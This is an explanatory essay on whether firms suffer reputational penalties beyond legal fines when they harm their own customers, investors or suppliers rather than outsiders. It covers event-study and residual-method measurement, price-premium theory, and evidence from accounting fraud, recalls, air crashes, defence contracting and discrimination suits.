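# Whether reputational penalties depend on harm falling on a firm's own customers

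## What is a reputational penalty and how is it measured?

A reputational penalty is the value a firm loses because others will trade with it only on worse terms after news of its misconduct. It excludes fines, damages and clean-up costs. Economists have estimated such losses since the early 1980s, when Sam Peltzman studied false advertising, and they mostly do so by measuring how a firm's share price changes when the news comes out. Much of their work suggests that the loss depends on who was harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, report that earlier studies found large losses where the misconduct affected customers, suppliers or investors, and losses too small to distinguish from chance where it affected people who had no dealings with the firm. If that is right, markets do much to deter fraud but little to deter pollution,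 which is left almost entirely to the law.

Beech-Nut, an American baby-food maker, sold as apple juice for infants what turned out to be sugar water coloured with caramel. The company had cheated the very people it needed to go on selling to, and it lost money once the fraud came out. Now imagine an electroplating company that tips toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and ruins the catch of the fishermen downstream. The fishermen buy nothing from the company, so they have no purchases to withhold, and the company's actual customers get the same plating as before. Does the plating company lose anything beyond what a court makes it pay? Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, used both examples. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor at the University of Washington who has co-written much of the research in this field, returned to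 them in a 2012 survey, *Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*

### Reputation as better terms of trade

In the survey, Karpoff defines a firm's reputation as the present value of the better terms it gets because others trust it. Present value is what future gains are worth today, with later gains counting for less. Buyers pay a trusted juice maker a little extra because they see no need to test the juice. Its bank charges a lower interest rate, and its suppliers ship before being paid. If these advantages are worth $10 million a year indefinitely and investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, the firm's reputation is worth $100 million. A scandal that destroys half of the advantages then costs the firm $50 million.

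Public esteem is different from reputation in Karpoff's sense. A widely disliked firm can keep all of its terms if the people who dislike it were never going to buy from it, or if they complain and buy anyway. Newspapers may denounce the plating company for months, but its reputation in this sense is intact until a customer holds out for a lower price, a lender asks for more interest or a good engineer turns down a job there. Anger becomes a reputational penalty only when it changes somebody's terms. Karpoff and colleagues note that customers may organise a boycott, for example, or that a waste incinerator with a bad record may find it costlier to get its next site. An economist can therefore say that a firm in public disgrace suffered no reputational penalty, though this sounds odd in ordinary usage.

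A counterparty is anyone who trades with the firm: a customer, investor, lender, supplier or employee. Some papers write "second party" or "related party" instead. An outsider, called a "third party" in most of the papers, is someone the firm harms who does not trade with it. The classification depends on who bears the harm. Among the British financial cases that Armour and colleagues sorted, mis-sold mortgage policies count as harm to customers, a late release of price-sensitive news counts as harm to the firm's own investors, and lax checks on money laundering count as harm to outsiders. A fisherman who owned some plated taps would also be a customer of the plating company, but the dumping would still count as harm to an outsider because it would not have made his taps any worse.

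### The event study

An event study measures how far a share price moves around the day news comes out, after allowing for movements in the rest of the market. Its advantage over company accounts is speed. If investors are reasonably rational and well informed, a share price reflects their best guess at the firm's future profits, so it drops as soon as bad news arrives, while the lost sales may take years to show up. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method back to a 1933 paper on stock splits, and the version in use today dates from the late 1960s.

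The researcher first fixes the event date. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, insist that this be the day investors first learn the news. They also advise keeping the event window, the run of days examined, as short as possible. Each extra day lets in more unrelated news. Most studies include the day after the event date, because firms often make announcements after the exchange closes, and many include the day before in case the news leaked.

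Next comes an estimate of how the share would have moved on those days without the news. The usual tool is the market model, a straight line fitted to the share's past returns (a return being the percentage change in value over a day):

normal return = α + β × market return

α is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and β is its sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. Armour and colleagues fit the line to 260 trading days ending two days before the announcement. They exclude the event days so that the scandal doesn't distort the estimate of normal returns.

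The abnormal return is whatever the line does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − normal return

Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return. With invented numbers, for a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2:

| Day | Market return | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day before the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
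| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −6.0% | −4.8% |
| Day after the news | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Total | | | | −5.0% |

If the firm was worth $2 billion beforehand, the news cost its shareholders about $100 million. The raw price changes would give $112 million, but about $12 million of that came from a general fall in the market that day.

Some researchers don't estimate α and β but subtract the market's return from the firm's, which assumes that α is zero and β is one. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) uses this method to study 585 American enforcement actions for false accounting. MacKinlay recommends it only where there is no alternative. The choice seems to matter little over a window of a few days, because Armour and colleagues tried this method as a check and their results held up.

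One case proves very little, because share prices move for many reasons. The firms in the British sample were worth £23.6 billion on average, so an unexplained move of 1 percent is more than £200 million, while the fines and compensation averaged about a quarter of 1 percent of a firm's value. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns of many firms, hoping that unrelated news cancels out, and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would produce. In a small sample one or two firms can still distort the average, so Armour and colleagues cap the most extreme values before they test.

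Scandals also tend to come out in stages. A typical American firm first admits an irregularity, then announces that the Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating, then faces charges and a shareholder lawsuit. The process lasts more than four years on average. Karpoff and colleagues multiplied the abnormal return on each announcement date by the firm's market value the day before, then added up the dollar amounts. They left out the days in between, which reduced noise and, more importantly, avoided overstating the losses. About a third of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the period, and counting every day would have attributed the loss of nearly all the value of many of them to the scandal.

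### The residual method

A fall in market value is not yet a reputational penalty, since part of it is money that investors expect the firm to pay out. Nobody can observe the reputational part directly, so researchers get at it by subtraction:

reputational penalty = fall in market value − legal penalties − other direct costs

Legal penalties here include fines, damages, compensation and any clean-up or compliance work that a court or regulator orders. Accounting cases need one more deduction. If managers have exaggerated the firm's assets or earnings, its share price was too high and will fall when the truth comes out, even if nobody trusts the firm any less. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a firm with $100 of assets on its books and a market value of 1.5 times that, or $150. The managers add a fictitious $10 of assets, and the market value rises to $165. When the exaggeration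 is revealed, the value returns to $150, and the $15 drop only corrects the inflated price. To estimate this amount for actual firms, they multiplied the largest write-off each firm made in any one year of its enforcement period by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

Karpoff's 2012 survey works through the case of Xerox, the photocopier maker, which had to restate its earnings for the late 1990s. News of the misconduct took about $5 billion off the company's market value. Of this, $1.139 billion reversed the earlier inflation of the share price, and legal penalties accounted for $0.523 billion:

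$5bn − $1.139bn − $0.523bn ≈ $3.34bn

The survey gives the first deduction as $1.039 billion, but Karpoff's start and end values for it differ by $1.139 billion. This discrepancy would change the result by only 3 percent. The remaining $3.34 billion is the estimated reputational penalty, more than six times the legal penalties. It is about two thirds of the whole loss, close to the share that Karpoff and colleagues found in the aggregate losses of 384 firms accused of false accounting.

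### What can go wrong with the residual

The trouble with a residual is that every mistake in the other terms ends up in it.

The right legal penalty to subtract is the one investors expected on the day of the news, but no one has a record of that. Researchers instead use the penalty the firm eventually received, assuming that investors guess correctly on average. This is reasonable for a large sample but can be badly off for a single firm. If Xerox's shareholders had expected $1.5 billion in penalties, the residual would drop to about $2.36 billion, with no change in anyone's trust. Even the eventual penalty can change. Regulators fined the telecoms company WorldCom $2.28 billion and later cut the fine to $750 million. Environmental penalties look especially hard to foresee, since Karpoff and colleagues could explain very little of the variation in them by the size of the firm or the kind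 of violation.

Some of these errors shrink the residual instead. In the accounting study, Karpoff and colleagues ignored the tax relief that firms get on many settlements and did not discount penalties that arrived two years or more after the news, so they probably subtracted too much. Firms seldom report legal fees, however, and leaving these out makes the residual too large. Even when Karpoff and colleagues assumed that defence costs were as large as all the fines and settlements together, the residual still made up more than half of the total loss. For accounting fraud, at least, unreported legal fees would have to be very large to overturn the result.

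A more awkward problem is that the residual method counts lost profits from the misconduct itself as reputational loss. When a bank has to stop mis-selling insurance, for example, it loses that income and its share price falls, even though no customer has asked for better terms. Armour and colleagues tested for this among the 26 cases in which a firm had wronged its customers or investors. They compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that did not, such as careless handling of customers' confidential data. If lost profits were inflating the estimates, residuals should have been larger for the profitable misconduct, but they found no such difference. With only 26 cases, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

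A firm that dumped waste to save money must pay to treat it once it is caught. In the environmental study of Karpoff and colleagues, the average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, while the average cost of compliance or clean-up work forced on a firm was $59.97 million. Subtracting only the fines from a firm's loss in market value would therefore leave what looked like a large reputational penalty but was actually the cost of this work.

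The residual can also include losses unrelated to trust. Karpoff and colleagues knowingly include the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new internal controls. They also assume that investors still value the corrected figures at the old multiple. But a firm that faked its earnings may also have faked its growth, and investors who discover this will pay a lower multiple even if they trust the new management. As a check, Karpoff and colleagues raised the multiple by half and still found a reputational loss more than five times the legal penalties. The size of the estimated loss for accounting fraud is therefore open to dispute, but a correction would have to be large to eliminate it.

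News can also leak before the event window opens, in which case the estimate misses part of the share price fall and comes out too small. A wider window captures more of the reaction to the leak, but also more unrelated price movement. Britain in the 2000s was unusually well suited to measurement because the Financial Services Authority, its financial regulator at the time, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation quiet until they had decided on a penalty, then published everything in a single statement. Even so, Armour and colleagues had to drop 43 of 83 statements about listed companies: 28 because the news had already surfaced, 7 because the regulator had put no figure on the compensation, 5 because other news about the company broke at the same time, and 3 because the company had changed hands. They concede that rumours may have circulated even in the remaining 40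 cases.

Researchers often don't know what the firm paid. The best-known study of polluters, a 2005 paper by Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly, covered 478 violations but had documented fines for only 148, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Treating the other 330 violations as having no fine inflates the residual, while dropping them may leave a sample weighted towards more serious or better reported cases. Share prices can be missing too. Of the 384 firms in the accounting study, 190 failed or left the stock exchange while the authorities were still pursuing them, so Karpoff and colleagues could not measure what those firms lost after trading stopped.

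### Forecast or punishment?

A firm's share price falls mostly because investors expect it to earn less, not because they are punishing it. A shareholder who thinks that parents will stop buying the juice will accept less for her shares, whether or not the fraud offends her. If a fund sells in disgust for less than the shares are still worth, another investor gets a bargain. The penalty itself comes later, when parents switch brands and the bank asks for more interest. Investors impose a share of it only when the firm needs new money and they demand a higher return for it, and in that role they are counterparties like any lender.

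The residual reflects investors' forecast, which can be wrong. If they overreact to the news, the residual overstates the penalty, and the price should later recover. Armour and colleagues followed prices for ten days after each announcement and saw no rebound among the firms that had wronged customers or investors. Ten days is a short window, so firms' later results are a better check. Karpoff and colleagues cite work by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs on other kinds of misconduct, which linked reputational losses to both lower subsequent earnings and a higher cost of capital.

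## Why might markets punish harm to customers but not harm to strangers?

After a scandal, investors may expect a firm's counterparties to leave or demand better terms. Whether they are right depends on why buyers trusted the firm.

### What keeps a seller honest

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the standard account. It assumes a market in which no court enforces promises about quality, buyers cannot check quality until they have paid, and managers care only about money. If a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next time they shop, and none of them goes back. The firm cannot re-enter the trade under a new name.

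Even this threat does not work if competition has driven the price down to cost. A firm that earns nothing extra on future sales loses nothing when they disappear, so it will cheat. Buyers who want good quality therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which the seller forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to protection money. It need not make sellers rich, because it attracts rivals, and sellers then compete by spending on brand names, signs and fancy shopfronts. This spending acts as collateral because it would be worthless to a known cheat.

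The economist Carl Shapiro reached a simpler version at about the same time. He set it out in a working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), and published the research as *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). Suppose a firm sells one batch of goods a year at a price p. A good batch costs c to make, the worst batch it could pass off as good costs c₀, and the interest rate is r. An honest firm earns p − c every year. A cheat earns p − c₀ this year and nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore saves c − c₀ once and forfeits p − c in every later year, a stream worth (p − c)/r today. The firm stays honest if

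c − c₀ ≤ (p − c)/r

which is the same as a price of at least c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose a year's supply of apple juice for infants costs $10 million to make, and the same amount of coloured sugar water costs $4 million. A firm that sold sugar water as juice would save $6 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, parents have to pay at least $10.6 million a year to make cheating unprofitable, because a premium of $0.6 million a year is worth $6 million today. If they pay $11 million, the premium is $1 million a year, worth $10 million, and a firm that lost it by switching to sugar water would end up $4 million worse off.

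The premium needed to keep the firm honest depends on how soon parents find out. If they took three years, the firm would collect the saving three times before it lost anything, and by Shapiro's formula the premium would have to be about $2 million a year. If there were an even chance each year that nobody noticed, it would have to be $1.2 million. At a premium of $1 million, the firm would cheat in either case. The law can reduce the premium needed by raising the minimum legal quality. If the cheapest drink that the firm could legally sell as juice cost $7 million to make, it could save at most $3 million by cutting quality within the law, and a premium of $0.3 million would be enough.

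A price premium cannot deter a firm from cheating if everyone knows it is about to close, because it has no later sales to lose. Klein and Leffler also consider a firm that cheats and expands its sales while its reputation is still good. They find that at an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium will still deter such a firm unless it can increase its output more than twentyfold.

### The same saving with a different victim

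Now suppose that the juice is real, but for one year the firm dumps its waste into a river instead of treating it, which also saves $6 million. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, and the newspapers report it. The juice hasn't changed, and the firm would still forfeit $10 million if it ever sold parents sugar water, so they have the same reason as before to trust the label. They continue to pay $11 million, and the firm keeps the $6 million minus whatever a court makes it pay.

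The fishermen's loss appears nowhere in the inequality. It could be $1 million or $100 million, and the parents' decision would be the same.

The argument is that buyers protect themselves but learn nothing about their own deal from harm to an outsider, so the firm's terms of trade don't change. Armour and colleagues derived the hypothesis for their British study from this reasoning, which also underlies the plating example that Karpoff and colleagues used. Each step in the argument has exceptions.

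### Can buyers protect themselves?

To protect themselves, buyers need to know about the wrong, understand how it affects them and be able to buy elsewhere. Klein and Leffler assume that news travels among buyers at no cost. In practice, a parent who warns other parents goes to some trouble and gets nothing for it. Some defects also stay hidden after purchase. Shapiro gives the example of safety features, which a buyer may never need to test. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law, discusses business models that depend on people's lack of choice, capacity or information. A firm with such a model might mistreat its customers for years without losing them.

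These failures weaken the first step, but they don't help the fishermen. They only mean that some firms will also go unpunished for wronging customers.

### What can buyers learn from harm to a stranger?

The second step is easier to dispute. In Klein and Leffler's model, every manager is equally selfish and every firm has the same costs, so buyers learn nothing about a firm's character from its misconduct because they already assume that any seller would cheat if it were profitable. Real firms differ, so misconduct may be informative. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, suggests it may show that a firm cares little about harming others, prefers quick gains to later ones, or finds it unusually expensive to take care.

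Managers' impatience would matter even in Shapiro's arithmetic. Suppose parents conclude from the dumping that the juice maker's managers discount the future at 20 percent a year, not the 10 percent they had assumed. To such managers, a premium of $1 million a year is worth only $5 million, less than the $6 million they could save by selling sugar water. Parents who worked this out would stop trusting the juice, even though the dumping had not contaminated it.

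The more familiar worry is carelessness, since a firm that lets its waste tanks leak may also neglect the machines that sterilise its bottles. Karpoff and colleagues mention an earlier argument that customers may doubt a firm's products once they learn it has falsified documents or discharged waste.

How much buyers should infer from misconduct depends on how it happened. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, a draft chapter on criminal settlements, expect sophisticated counterparties to ask whether senior managers were involved, how many offices took part and how long the misconduct lasted. American courts can convict a firm for what one junior employee did against orders, and a buyer learns little from such a conviction. A customer also has little reason to worry about bribery confined to a firm's Nigerian office if the customer never deals with that office.

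Iacobucci points out that legal fines also affect what buyers learn from an offence. If the fine is trivial, most firms may commit the offence, so buyers learn nothing about any one of them. If the fine is heavy, only an unusually reckless firm takes the risk, so its offence is more revealing. But a heavy fine also deters many bad firms, which makes a clean record less reassuring. Raising fines can therefore widen or narrow the gap between how buyers judge offenders and how they judge other firms. His model concerns wrongs against a firm's own counterparties, but the same reasoning would apply to pollution if it revealed a trait that buyers cared about.

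However, a firm may be loyal to its customers at other people's expense. The juice maker dumps waste because it is profitable, and it sells real juice for the same reason. The managers in Klein and Leffler's model are also motivated only by profit. Parents who trusted the firm only because its price premium gave it a reason to sell real juice never assumed that it cared about fishermen, so news of the dumping should not surprise them.

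Customers may even have gained from the dumping. If it makes each batch cheaper to produce and rival firms do the same, competition will pass some of the saving on in lower prices, and customers will pay more once the dumping stops. Investors may also be relieved that the regulator did not uncover a wrong against customers or investors. Armour and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why share prices in the British study rose very slightly after announcements of harm to outsiders, though the rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

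The reply is strongest where a firm harmed outsiders deliberately and at a profit, because managers seeking profit also have reason to treat customers well. It is much weaker for accidents, since a careless firm does not choose whom it hurts. Forged test results should also worry buyers. A firm that forges them lies when it expects nobody to check, and buyers pay a premium because they cannot check for themselves.

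### Other reasons to leave

The third step can fail because some buyers have moral preferences and will not deal with a polluter, even if they trust its product. Alexander and Arlen accept that a firm could lose some business this way after a notorious environmental crime. They think, however, that most people act mainly in their own interest and that the anger fades. Researchers have since studied whether buyers act on such moral preferences, with mixed results.

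Business buyers may also drop a supplier to protect themselves, even if they have no moral objection to what it did. A supermarket that stocks the juice could face protests at its own stores, and a carmaker that buys from the plating company could end up in court if the law made it answer for its suppliers. Someone else has to create these risks, such as protesters who do object or a legislature that extends liability, so fear of blame mostly passes on pressure from others. It can greatly magnify that pressure, because one nervous supermarket chain can end a supplier's sales to thousands of shoppers who have never heard of the river.

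Finally, the news may make regulation more likely. A manufacturer that needs plated parts for the next ten years may look for a second supplier if it thinks inspectors could shut down the first. Alexander and Arlen note that lenders may also doubt a firm's financial health and refuse to lend on good terms if a crime suggests that the firm will keep offending and paying penalties. But rules that apply to the whole industry raise costs at every plating company, so a customer gains nothing by moving to another one.

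Investors who expect such rules will pay less for the shares. Like the cost of forced clean-up work, the expected cost of the rules inflates the residual unless researchers subtract it. They could therefore report a reputational loss after an oil spill even if no customer or lender had changed its terms.

### When does leaving make a buyer safer?

According to Alexander and Arlen, counterparties react to news about a firm only if it raises the harm they expect from future dealings with the firm and they can reduce that harm by leaving or changing their terms. This condition is more exact than the usual division between customers and outsiders. It means that the news gives a buyer a reason to act only if it raises the harm she expects from staying more than the harm she expects from leaving.

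A paint factory might sell much of its paint in the surrounding town, where its fumes make residents ill, including many of its customers. But a customer who switches to another brand still breathes the same air. Switching doesn't reduce the harm she expects, so as a buyer she has no reason to do it. The same is true of a fisherman who owns taps from the plating company.

Alexander and Arlen themselves discuss price-fixing, where the victims are customers harmed through the goods they buy. But if every supplier has joined the cartel, these customers have nowhere cheaper to go, and the offenders may lose little business.

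A firm can also lose customers for harming a stranger if the harm reveals a danger to the customers themselves. Suppose a tyre bursts and the car hits a cyclist, leaving the driver unhurt. The cyclist never bought anything from the tyre maker, but every driver with the same tyres now knows that they may burst, and can avoid the danger by changing brands. On this reasoning, the tyre maker should lose a good deal of business.

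| Case | Victims | Buyer's risk if she stays | Buyer's risk if she leaves | Predicted loss of business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sugar water sold as juice | Customers | Rises | No rise | Large |
| Price-fixing by every supplier | Customers | Rises | Rises as much | Small |
| Fumes over the factory's own town | Residents, many of them customers | Rises | Rises as much | None |
| Waste in a distant river | Outsiders | No rise | No rise | None |
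| Burst tyre that injures a cyclist | Outsider | Rises | No rise | Large |

The table leaves aside moral preferences and the other indirect routes, but it still suggests a problem for studies that sort cases only by victim. Price-fixing cases lower the average loss for harm to customers, and cases like the burst tyre raise the average for harm to outsiders. A study with many such cases could find only a modest difference between the two groups even if buyers responded strongly to their own exposure.

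A buyer can also protect herself without leaving. She may stay if the firm lowers its price, or replaces the managers responsible and brings in an outside monitor. Alexander and Arlen count the cost of reforms that reassure counterparties as part of the reputational loss, so a firm can suffer a reputational penalty even if it keeps every customer.

### Why angry buyers may stay

If everyone in the town stopped buying the paint, the factory might have to clean up its fumes, but that doesn't give any one resident a reason to stop. The same is true of parents who are angry about the river.

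Suppose that 100,000 parents buy the juice, and each pays $10 of the $1 million premium. Each would pay $30 to see the river clean again and $20 to avoid the trouble of finding another juice. If they all left and the firm gave in, every parent would be $10 better off. But if only one parent leaves, she takes on that trouble and the river stays dirty, because the firm loses only $10 a year after just saving $6 million. If the others do leave, the river recovers without her. Each parent therefore does better by staying, whatever the others do.

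Deliberately punishing a firm requires people to give something up, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Because of this free-rider problem, many economists expect little from moral outrage in large markets. Iacobucci distinguishes deliberate punishment from the reaction of a buyer who simply no longer wants the deal, which doesn't suffer from free riding. A parent who stops buying sugar water, for example, is protecting her own child and needs no one else to join in. Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, used the same idea to interpret their results, arguing that only people a firm might harm will make the sacrifice needed to punish it.

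Free riding doesn't discourage every customer who objects to the dumping. A parent who wants the river to recover has reason to leave the boycott to others. But another parent may dislike giving her child a polluter's juice, and she gets what she wants by changing brands, even if nobody follows her and the dumping goes on. A supermarket chain that buys half of the firm's juice may also be able to stop the dumping on its own by threatening to leave.

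## How much do firms lose when they wrong investors, customers or suppliers?

False accounting has the best data of any wrong against investors, customers or suppliers, and some of the largest losses for the firm. Karpoff and colleagues gathered all 585 cases that US federal authorities opened for false books or poor accounting controls between 1978 and 2002, and followed them until November 2005. On average, a firm lost a quarter of its market value on the first day of bad news, usually before any regulator made an announcement.

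| News | Announcements with price data | Average abnormal return on the day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sign of trouble, such as an admitted irregularity | 328 | −25.2% |
| Firm discloses an investigation | 230 | −14.4% |
| Authorities first announce their case | 256 | −9.6% |
| Investors file a class action | 167 | −8.9% |
| Authorities resolve their case | 194 | −4.9% |
| Investors settle the class action | 105 | −4.0% |

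Shares in Platinum Software, for example, fell 64 percent when the company said that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to restate its results. Few firms went through every stage, so adding up the rows does not give a typical firm's loss. The 384 firms with both share prices and accounts lost an average of 38 percent of their market value over all of their own announcement days.

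Those 384 firms lost $152.5 billion between them, which divides as follows:

| Part of the loss | Total | Share | Per dollar of inflated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal penalties | $13.6 billion | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Reversal of the inflated share price | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Reputational penalty (the residual) | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |

For every dollar by which managers had exaggerated a firm's value, the firm lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus about three dollars more. Regulators and courts took only 36 cents of that additional loss.

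A few very large firms dominate these totals. The average firm lost $397 million, but the median firm lost only $21.5 million. For 78 of the 384 firms, about one in five, the residual was zero or negative, so the method detected no reputational penalty.

### How much depends on the reversal?

The least reliable number in the second table is the $37.4 billion, which is based on each firm's largest yearly write-off. Firms also write off assets for innocent reasons, such as selling a subsidiary at a loss, and including these write-offs makes the reversal too large and the reputational penalty too small. But where the database had no figure for a type of write-off, Karpoff and colleagues entered zero, which has the opposite effect.

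If the true reversal were twice the estimate, the reputational share would fall from 67 to 42 percent. It would fall to zero if the true reversal were 3.7 times the estimate.

They also tried a second method on 47 firms whose violations began after May 1996. They multiplied the total earnings each firm later withdrew by the typical ratio of share price to earnings in its industry. The average reversal was $193 million, against $370 million by the write-off method. This smaller reversal raised reputation's share of these firms' losses from 47 percent to 72 percent. They kept the write-off method as their main one partly because it gave the smaller reputational penalty. A range of half to three quarters is a safer estimate of reputation's share of the loss than the single figure of 67 percent.

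Differences between firms give some further reason to believe that the residual measures lost trust. The residual was a larger share of the loss in firms that spent money on research or held many intangible assets, such as brands and patents. Customers and suppliers of such firms have to rely on promises that are hard to put in a contract, so trust should matter more to them under Klein and Leffler's theory. The evidence is only moderately strong, since chance alone would produce each of these two results about one time in fifteen.

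### Customers who leave over the accounts

Johnson, Xie and Yi looked at customers directly, because a residual does not show who changed their terms. According to CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014), a digest of their paper, firms caught in fraud lost revenue and had to spend more on selling. Each 1 percent drop in the share of sales going to a particular customer cost the median firm $1.23 million in net income. The resulting loss of wealth was much larger than the fines.

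This supports the large residual with evidence from sales instead of share prices. But some of these customers may have been leaving anyway, because managers sometimes falsify accounts to hide that a business is already failing.

This finding also makes it slightly harder to sort cases by victim. False accounts deceive investors and may leave the firm's products as good as ever, but they can still give customers a reason to protect themselves. A factory that has bought a machine, for example, needs the maker to survive long enough to honour the warranty and supply spare parts. Karpoff and colleagues mention customers' worry about this as one source of reputational loss.

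### False advertising, recalls and air crashes

The evidence on wrongs against customers is older and less settled. In *The Effects of FTC Advertising Regulation*, Peltzman (1981) studied firms that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, had accused of deceptive advertising. Their market value fell by more than the agency's orders seemed likely to cost them. Part of that gap may be profit the firms could no longer make from the deception.

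Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied recalls of cars and drugs. They concluded that shareholders lost considerably more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the faulty goods. Competitors' shares fell too, so investors may have expected buyers to distrust the whole type of product or regulators to tighten the rules for everyone. Competitors should have gained if buyers had simply switched to safer brands.

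The car results have not held up well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined them in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*. They corrected problems in the car data and found little evidence of a significant loss. Stephan's student thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, examined 201 American recalls from 1980 to 2016. The average abnormal return was indistinguishable from zero, whether measured over two or five days on either side of the announcement.

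The later work undermines the idea that any defect that reaches customers will cost the maker a lot, but it doesn't prove that drivers ignore defects. Carmakers announce many recalls, most of them for faults that a garage can fix free of charge, and a prompt recall may even reassure owners. The loss may also be too small to detect. For a carmaker worth $50 billion, a reputational penalty of $100 million would lower its value by 0.2 percent, which ordinary price movements would easily hide.

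Air crashes make a cleaner comparison, because the victims are customers in every case. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *The Role of Market Forces in Promoting Air Travel Safety*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault, such as those caused by pilot error, from crashes with other causes. Share prices fell significantly only for the airlines at fault, although passengers had died in both groups. A crash caused by a careless crew reveals a risk on the airline's future flights that travellers can avoid by changing airlines, whereas changing airlines wouldn't protect them from a freak storm. Some of the fall may reflect higher insurance premiums, though an insurer that charges a careless airline more is also a counterparty changing its terms.

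Fewer studies examine wrongs against suppliers separately. Karpoff and Lott's 1993 study of corporate fraud grouped suppliers with customers and other private parties, and found that reputational losses were important for frauds against the group as a whole.

### When the buyer has nowhere else to go

A customer who knows it has been cheated may still have to keep buying from the firm. The standard example is military procurement, where the customer is a government. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence*, studied American contractors accused of defrauding the Pentagon. Those outside the hundred largest lost market value and later lost government business. The largest contractors' share prices fell much less, and there was little sign that they lost government work afterwards.

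A lack of alternative suppliers could produce this result even if the Pentagon distrusted both groups equally. Suppose a navy learns that a shipyard has padded its bills, and now expects the yard to overcharge it by $20 million on the next ship. If a second yard would build the ship for $5 million more than the first yard's quoted price, the navy will switch unless the first yard offers a discount of at least $15 million. If the second yard would charge $50 million more, the navy does better to stay with the first, even without a discount. The first yard may then lose nothing, although the navy distrusts it just as much.

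Federal contract spending is concentrated. POGO's *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002), a report by an American watchdog group, found that 43 contractors received over 45 percent of all federal contract dollars in 1999. Forty-three firms would be enough for strong competition in ordinary goods such as office furniture, but only a few of them can build specialized products such as submarines.

Large contractors may have been penalized lightly for reasons other than a shortage of rivals. They may have political influence, as the title of the 1999 paper suggests. A fraud on one contract is also a smaller part of a large firm's business, so it should move the share price less even if the customer reacts in the same way. Comparing contractors by size alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

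From 2013 to 2017, the Defense Department signed contracts worth more than $334 billion with contractors that had an indictment, fine, conviction or settlement for fraud. The figure comes from the department's report to Congress, which Aftergood (2019) summarised in *Defense Contracting Fraud*. Nobody knows how much these firms would have won with clean records, so the figure cannot measure their reputational penalty.

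A better test compares accused firms with others before and after the accusation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, did this for 296 accusations that whistleblowers filed between 2000 and 2012. The False Claims Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. After an accusation, federal agencies spent as much with the firm as before, but they replaced about 14 percent of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency pays whatever costs the firm reports plus a profit margin, so a dishonest firm can inflate the bill, whereas under a fixed-price contract the firm pays for any overrun.

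The agencies therefore kept buying from the contractor but protected themselves with terms that were worse for the firm, which now bore the risk of overruns. Where the investigation ended in a settlement, they also cut their business with the firm by about 15 percent. A buyer with few alternatives can still penalize a firm that cheats it, but it reacts more mildly than the price premium theory assumes, in which every cheated buyer stops buying for good.

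### Employees who sue

Employees trade with a firm, as customers do, and mistreating them seems to reduce its stock market value very little. Dougal, Griffin and Hutton (2026), in *Workplace discrimination lawsuits against U.S. public corporations*, collected federal discrimination suits from 1992 to 2018, using a panel of more than 11,000 listed companies. When an employee sued, the average abnormal return over a five-day window was −0.04 or −0.06 percent, depending on how they estimated the normal return. The median loss was about $1.1 million. They suggest that the loss from a typical suit may be closer to the cost of lawyers and a settlement than to a large loss of reputation.

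The complaints were serious. Nearly half of those reviewed alleged harassment, and more than half alleged retaliation. But they were only allegations, and investors may have expected many to fail. News that one employee has sued also gives customers no reason to doubt the product, and other employees may have known about the problem for years.

A firm's first suit brought a larger fall, about 0.15 percent on average. For firms that had already faced eleven or more, the average was practically zero. Dougal and colleagues take this to mean that investors learn something about the workplace from the first suit and that later ones mostly confirm it. If so, the near-zero figure understates what a bad employer loses, because an event study can only detect a change in what investors believe. Such a firm may already have to offer higher wages to attract staff, and its share price would reflect that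 before the twelfth suit.

### The case for smaller losses

The main dissent from the literature on large reputational penalties also comes from a study of lawsuits co-written by Irena Hutton. In *How Much Do Corporate Defendants Really Lose?*, Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) collected 83,260 suits filed in American federal courts. They tested whether press coverage, the prospect of further suits and the defendant's willingness to settle, rather than reputation, could explain why defendants lose market value. They attributed the losses to these factors except in securities litigation, where investors sue over misleading information. Several indirect measures of reputation supported this conclusion.

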